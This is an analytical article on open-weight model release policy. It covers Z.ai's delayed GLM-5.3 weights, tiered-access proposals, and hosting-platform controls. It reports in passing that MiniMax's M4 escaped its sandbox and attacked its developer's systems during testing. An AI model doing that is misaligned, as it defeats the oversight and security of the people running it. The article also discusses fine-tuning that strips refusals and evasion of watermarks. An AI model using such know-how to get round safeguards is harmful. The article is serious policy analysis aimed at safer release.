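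A thorough worst-case test is harder to fit in because testers have to collect training material, fine-tune one or more copies of the model, run the tests again and check the surprising results. Even CAISI needed more than two weeks to publish its evaluation of GLM-5.3.

Fixing a serious problem in that time would have been even harder. Z.ai could have trained the model to refuse more requests, but attackers could easily have undone that. A more lasting fix, such as weakening the model's hacking skills as Moonshot later did, would have taken more training and another round of tests.

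The announcement of the delay also suggests that Z.ai had mostly decided to release the weights. DataNorth reports that the company promised them two weeks after launch, once evaluation and hardening were complete. That condition allowed Z.ai to wait longer, but customers and competitors now expected the weights on a particular date, and the company had not published any threshold that would justify missing it. The testing could therefore have changed the decision, but probably only if it had found something shocking.

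The delay may have been more useful as a head start for defenders. Z.ai's partners could use GLM-5.3 to look for software flaws before everyone else had the weights, and Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, as Axios reports. But two weeks is a short time to find flaws, fix them and get the fixes to users.

A developer could make such a delay more meaningful by publishing its threshold before testing. For example, it might promise to hold the weights for another three months if a fine-tuned copy completes more than a certain number of attacks. Outsiders could then see whether it kept the promise.

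Some Chinese developers have since announced stricter policies. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), a report for China's state-run *Global Times*, describes a new DeepSeek policy that sets stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. The start-up MiniMax has restricted some abilities in the public version of its new M4 model and will provide them separately to a limited number of Chinese research institutions. During testing, M4 had combined several flaws to escape its sandbox and attack MiniMax's own systems. Removing abilities from the public version could protect people for longer than a delay would, provided attackers can't cheaply train them back in.

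### Three other proposals

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, proposed tiers of openness in 2025. CFG's *Beyond the binary* recommends that government AI safety institutes develop risk thresholds and testing methods, which developers would apply. Developers could present their evidence as a safety case, which supports precise claims about a model's safety with test results and reasoning.

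Most models could still have public weights. If a model exceeded the safety thresholds but was valuable for science, the developer could let approved researchers download it, much as UK Biobank controls access to its medical data. The comparison is limited because one leaked copy of the weights could give anyone access to the model. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox without getting its weights. CFG accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

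Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, concentrates on the testing itself. Developers often fail to specify which attacker they have in mind, so it's hard to interpret their results or compare them with another company's. Zhang wants them to describe the attacker before the tests start, using six attributes:

- technical skill
- prior knowledge of the field, such as biology
- organisational capacity
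- equipment and other infrastructure
- money
- time

Before testing, a developer might define the attacker as a group of four people with biology degrees, a basic laboratory, $50,000 and six months. It would then have to test whether the model helps that group, and couldn't switch to a less capable attacker after seeing a worrying result. Medical researchers write down their analysis plans before a trial for a similar reason. The gpt-oss study did some of this by specifying an attacker's skills and budget.

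The main limitation is that Zhang doesn't say what should happen after a bad result, and leaves staged release and acceptable levels of risk to future work. A developer could therefore follow the proposal fully, find that the model would greatly help the imagined attacker, and still publish the weights.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that an independent body, rather than the developer, place every model in one of three access tiers. Tier 1 models are for learning and can have public weights. Tier 2 models are for research and development, and users may have to register for the more capable ones. Tier 3 covers the most powerful models, whose weights nobody may publish, though approved organisations could use them under supervision.

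The independent body rates a model's capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use and demonstrated safety. Each rating points to a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest one decides:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

Here *C* stands for capability, *A* for autonomy, *D* for domain, and *S* for use and safety. If three ratings are Tier 1 and the fourth is Tier 3, the model goes in Tier 3. A model that hasn't met its tier's safety requirements gets the narrowest access the tier allows, or moves up a tier until the developer provides better evidence.

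| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tse and colleagues | The developer | Tests of modified copies, comparison with other models, and society's defences | The developer restricts or suspends the release |
| CFG | Developers, using thresholds from AI safety institutes | Tests against specific threats, possibly in a safety case | Approved users only, a sandbox, or no open release |
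| Zhang | The developer | Tests based on an attacker chosen in advance | Not specified |
| Toh and Jain | An independent body | The developer's stated purpose and safety evidence, which the body audits | Narrower access or a higher tier |

The proposals from CFG and from Toh and Jain both expect the developer to show that a model is safe enough, which may be impossible for the strongest models. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic warned that it might soon struggle to rule out the next level of danger in its own models. A strict regulator could therefore block every model near the frontier, while a lenient one would have to accept weak evidence.

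Toh and Jain's safety requirements could be especially hard to meet because they include safeguards that survive malicious fine-tuning, and current refusal training rarely does. The independent body might have to restrict many Tier 2 models that pose little danger, unless it accepted other evidence, such as proof that a model lacked dangerous skills.

### One model, two answers

Heron, a hypothetical open-weight programming model, can work for hours on a company's servers without asking for approval. Even after fine-tuning, its hacking skills are 14 months behind those of the best closed models and about equal to those of several models already available to download. An attacker could remove its refusals in an afternoon.

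Under the framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer would first assume the worst about Heron's users and safeguards, since anyone could run the model and a modified copy would soon appear. But the worst-case tests show that a modified copy would give attackers little they don't already have, and defenders have had more than a year to prepare for these skills. The developer would therefore probably put Heron in the green zone and publish the weights.

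Toh and Jain's model gives a different answer. Heron's capability and its intended use in software development both point to Tier 2. The field's risk might point to Tier 1, since programming isn't high-risk in itself. However, Heron can act for long periods with authority over a company's systems, which points to Tier 3. The highest tier applies, max(2, 3, 1, 2) = 3, so the developer may not publish the weights.

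The framework's answer seems better for Heron alone, because withholding the model would give people little protection. Toh and Jain's answer makes more sense if the independent body had applied the same rule to earlier models, since attackers then wouldn't have had equally good alternatives. The two schemes are most likely to give different answers for models that, like Heron, are highly autonomous but well behind the frontier.

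Heron also illustrates a problem with rating the autonomy of open-weight models, which depends partly on the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of long tasks. Heron's developer could leave out that software, claim that the model only answers questions and ask for a lower tier, but anyone who downloaded the weights could add the software. The independent body would therefore have to test Heron's autonomy with the best software available, just as it would have to test the model's capability after fine-tuning.

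### What hosting platforms can do

Once the weights are public, hosting sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and China's ModelScope have more influence over who gets them than the developer does. Tse and colleagues want these platforms to do some of the checks a closed developer would, such as verifying users' identities and monitoring use. Their framework's yellow zone allows a release only if the platforms also take precautions, but no platform helped write the framework or has to follow it.

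Some of the necessary tools already exist. Hugging Face lets a developer gate a model by requiring people to apply for access and approving each application by hand. Hugging Face's *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program* is a demonstration page that reproduces the application form for Z.ai's security partners. However, the site lists the weights of *GLM-5.3* itself as not gated.

Modified copies are harder to control and make it easier to get around limits on the original. GLM-5.3's model card links to three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones. These copies usually aren't suspicious, since most people compress a model to run it on cheaper hardware. According to noze, one set of compressed copies had nearly 75,000 downloads by September 2. If Hugging Face had started requiring approval to download the original that day, people could have downloaded those copies instead.

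Platforms could apply a model's restrictions to its copies, but Tse and colleagues cite research showing that these restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. Platforms would first need to identify the copies. Researchers have developed ways to infer which model a copy came from and to hide a watermark in the weights. A determined person can defeat both methods, but the methods could still help platforms find copies that careless or less skilled users upload.

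Platforms can also scan uploaded models. CFG describes a security tool called Guardian that has found vulnerabilities in thousands of models on Hugging Face. It looks for problems such as hidden backdoors, which could harm the person who downloads the model. A copy that no longer refuses harmful requests but otherwise works normally might still pass the scan.

A platform could look for such copies by running a short refusal test on the most popular versions of a high-risk model. Requiring users to apply for access to the copies it finds would make more sense than deleting them all. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, and security teams sometimes need a model that will analyse real attack commands, as Hugging Face did in July.

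Companies that host models for customers have more control than download sites do. GLM-5.3's licence requires hosts with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a Z.ai security review before offering the model as a service. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Smaller hosts are exempt, but an attacker could rent access from one of them just as easily. A rule based on the model's danger would therefore protect people better than one based on the host's revenue.
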